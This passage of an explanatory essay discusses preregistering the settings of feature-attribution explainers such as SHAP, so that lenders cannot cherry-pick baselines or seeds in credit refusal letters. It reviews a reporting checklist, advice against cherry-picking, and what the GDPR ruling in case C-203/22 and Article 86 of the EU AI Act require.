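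Vaccaro argues for preregistering experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. These experiments involve many defensible choices, and each extra run costs almost nothing. As a demonstration, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, instructions and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro's proposed preregistration template requires exact model versions, the full text of all instructions, and a count of the versions researchers tried during development. Vaccaro reports no trial of the template.

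Explainers also have many defensible settings and take little effort to run, so Vaccaro's argument applies to them by analogy. However, neither Vaccaro nor Hofman and colleagues tested explainer settings, and no known trial has tested preregistering them. One could give two groups of analysts the same model and the same incentive to play down one feature, require only one group to preregister its settings, and compare how often each group's explanations omit that feature.

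Results from fields with longer experience of preregistration are mixed. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites a finding by van den Akker and colleagues that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report all their registered hypotheses. A later comparison of 300 psychology papers with their registrations found that the plans often lacked detail and that the papers often deviated from them without disclosing it. But Brodeur and colleagues found that sufficiently detailed plans seem to reduce selective analysis in economics experiments.

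### Objections and replies

Researchers could do pilot runs first and preregister afterwards. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes a hypothetical physician who examines his patients, sees which of two hypotheses the cases support, and registers only that one. Vaccaro replies that researchers should have to disclose their pilot runs. They could still lie, but a written record makes lying riskier.

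A lender can't pilot settings on future applicants, but it may learn all it needs from past ones. In the earlier two-feature example, where the score is income + 2 × savings, switching the comparison from the average applicant to the near-cutoff group raises everyone's income attribution by 25 points and lowers everyone's savings attribution by 10. Among refused applicants with savings of 10, income is the leading reason for all of them under the first comparison, but only for those who earn less than 25 under the second. A lender that wants to play down income can therefore register the near-cutoff group in advance and keep income from being the leading reason in most of these applicants' letters.

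Registration only stops the lender from choosing a baseline separately for each letter, so the lender still needs a good reason for its choice. The quarterly check in the sample record would at least show how much depends on that choice.

A plan to "use a suitable background dataset" is so vague that it rules out almost nothing. Other gaps are hard to foresee. Maziarz describes a Dutch clinical trial in which researchers made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they couldn't have registered those decisions in advance. This problem is easier to solve for explainers than for experiments on people, because the record can include the program that produces the explanation, and the program can't run unless every setting has a value. Some of those values may be defaults, which change between versions, so the record also has to name the software version.

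Fixing a bad setting in advance, such as a zero baseline, doesn't make it any better. Suppose the lender discovers that 200 background rows are too few. Vaccaro's template allows for this with decision rules written in advance, such as the sample rule above. For unforeseen problems, Vaccaro, like Hofman and colleagues, allows changes as long as the researcher reports them. A lender could correct its record for future applicants and, if the old setting was seriously wrong, send new letters to past ones. It should keep the original explanations so that an auditor can check whether the corrections always favour the lender.

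Søgaard and colleagues worry that preregistration could push researchers towards predictable questions, since registered work may look more trustworthy. The usual reply is that researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. The worry matters little for loan refusal letters, because applicants gain nothing when a lender experiments with baselines. Developers looking for faults in a model do need to try unplanned settings, but the record of settings needn't restrict them, because it covers only the explanations the lender sends out.

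**Open reporting could make a preregistered plan unnecessary.** Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Historical transparency shows how the final analysis differs from the original plan. Contemporary transparency shows how it differs from other reasonable analyses, planned or not. Researchers provide contemporary transparency by explaining their choices, publishing their data and code, and showing whether their conclusions hold under other approaches. Rubin argues that readers with this information don't need to know the original plan. If a researcher planned one test and used another, readers should ask whether the second test was a good choice, which they can judge without knowing about the first.

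This is convincing for a published study of an open model. If income ranks first under every defensible setting, it doesn't matter when the researcher chose the setting used for the main result. If the ranking varies, a reader with the model and data can find out.

The argument is weaker for a refused applicant, who has neither. Rubin also assumes that readers can judge an analysis by the reasons for it, but here there are good reasons for both comparison groups, so the applicant can't tell from them whether the lender chose its group because the resulting explanation ranked savings first. A dated record can at least show that the lender chose the group before seeing that applicant's explanation. A lender that reports the results for both groups has less need of a record, although it could still leave out a third group whose results it didn't like.

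### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for anyone who reports attributions. They offer it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard. For each item, the right-hand column below gives an abuse that a truthful answer would help expose.

| Item | What to report | Abuse it would help to expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The model, its training data and the exact output explained | Explaining a different model from the one that made the decision |
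| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | Splitting income into salary, bonus and other income so that none ranks high |
| R3 | The baseline | Changing the comparison group from one applicant to the next |
| R4 | How the explainer fills in absent features or spreads its sampled points | Using conditional filling to shift blame to a feature the model ignores |
| R5 | The path or sampling method, and the number of steps or samples | Stopping at a small sample that happens to give a convenient ranking |
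| R6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Claiming a guarantee that the method doesn't provide |
| R7 | Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | Picking a lucky seed |
| R8 | The result of a sanity check | Presenting an explanation that hardly depends on the model |
| R9 | At least one fidelity score and one stability score | Presenting an explanation that fits the model badly |
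| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Hiding a correlation that makes the division of credit doubtful |

One sanity check for R8 is to replace the model's fitted parameters with random values and see whether the explanation changes. The edge detector that traced the handwritten digits would fail this check because its output would stay the same. R9 is the easiest item to manipulate because fidelity scores have their own settings.

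Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. The example uses TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. The baseline is 1,000 training rows with marginal filling. Under R10, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

The R7 entry, "exact computation; no sampling error", is true of the combinations of features, but not of the 1,000 rows if they represent a larger training set. A careful reader could notice this by comparing R3 with R7, which is an advantage of the checklist.

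The checklist covers what the user did, but not when they chose the settings or what else they tried. A lender that ran SHAP with both comparison groups and reported only the result it preferred could complete all ten items truthfully. Adding one line for the date the user fixed the settings and another for the number of other runs would close that gap, at least in principle.

### Recommendations against cherry-picking

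Hinns and colleagues advise the people who build, use and check explainers. Their advice was written for counterfactual explanations, but most of it applies to attributions too.

Developers of explainers should let users control every random seed and remove hidden sources of randomness where they can. Otherwise, a lender can blame chance when an auditor gets a different result. Users don't always have this control, as Hwang and colleagues found when one of Kernel SHAP's seeds had no effect in their setup.

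Providers, such as the lender, should make their explanations reproducible and disclose the full procedure, including the computing budget. They should state the budget in model runs or iterations rather than time, because a faster computer does more work in the same time. Rerunning the procedure would then expose an explanation that it can't produce. Hinns and colleagues suggest a policy for seeds that takes the choice away from the provider, such as a list declared in advance or an average over several seeds.

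Auditors should repeat the declared runs and then vary the seeds and other settings. Suppose savings ranks first with the lender's seed but in only 3 of 100 runs that differ only in the seed. The lender may have picked an unusual seed by chance, but the auditor has good reason to ask how it chose that seed. As the previous section explained, even repeated runs that match the declared results exactly can't rule out undisclosed runs.

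The advice to regulators is the most powerful because it removes choices altogether. Hinns and colleagues want each field, such as banking, to agree on standard procedures that every provider would follow. If all lenders had to use the same comparison group, none could pick a group for the results it gives. The commentary on Regulation B is a partial step, since it names two groups but leaves lenders free to choose between them. However, explanations produced under a single standard would answer only one question, which may not be the one a particular applicant asked.

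### What EU law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22, which concerned the right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its judgment, says an organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only an algorithm isn't enough. If the organisation says the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information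 to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment concerns the procedure that made the decision. An explainer run afterwards is not part of that procedure, so the ruling doesn't obviously require a lender to disclose SHAP's background rows or random seed. The case for disclosing the baseline is stronger, because an applicant can learn little from "Income −5, savings −20" about how the lender used their data without knowing the comparison group. A lender that relies on attributions to meet its duty should arguably name that group. The words "actually applied" also count against conditional filling when it would assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never used. A lender could avoid the baseline question by reporting how much more income or savings would have been enough for approval, which is close to what the court suggested.

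Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision using a model's score.

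It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the 2026 amendments leave other application dates unchanged. On that reading, the right already exists. However, the rules for this group of high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The postponed rules include the article that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any of them until then.

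Whichever date is right, Article 86 doesn't mention baselines, sample sizes or seeds. Neither the article nor the judgment requires a lender to fix an explainer's settings in advance or disclose the explanations it discarded.
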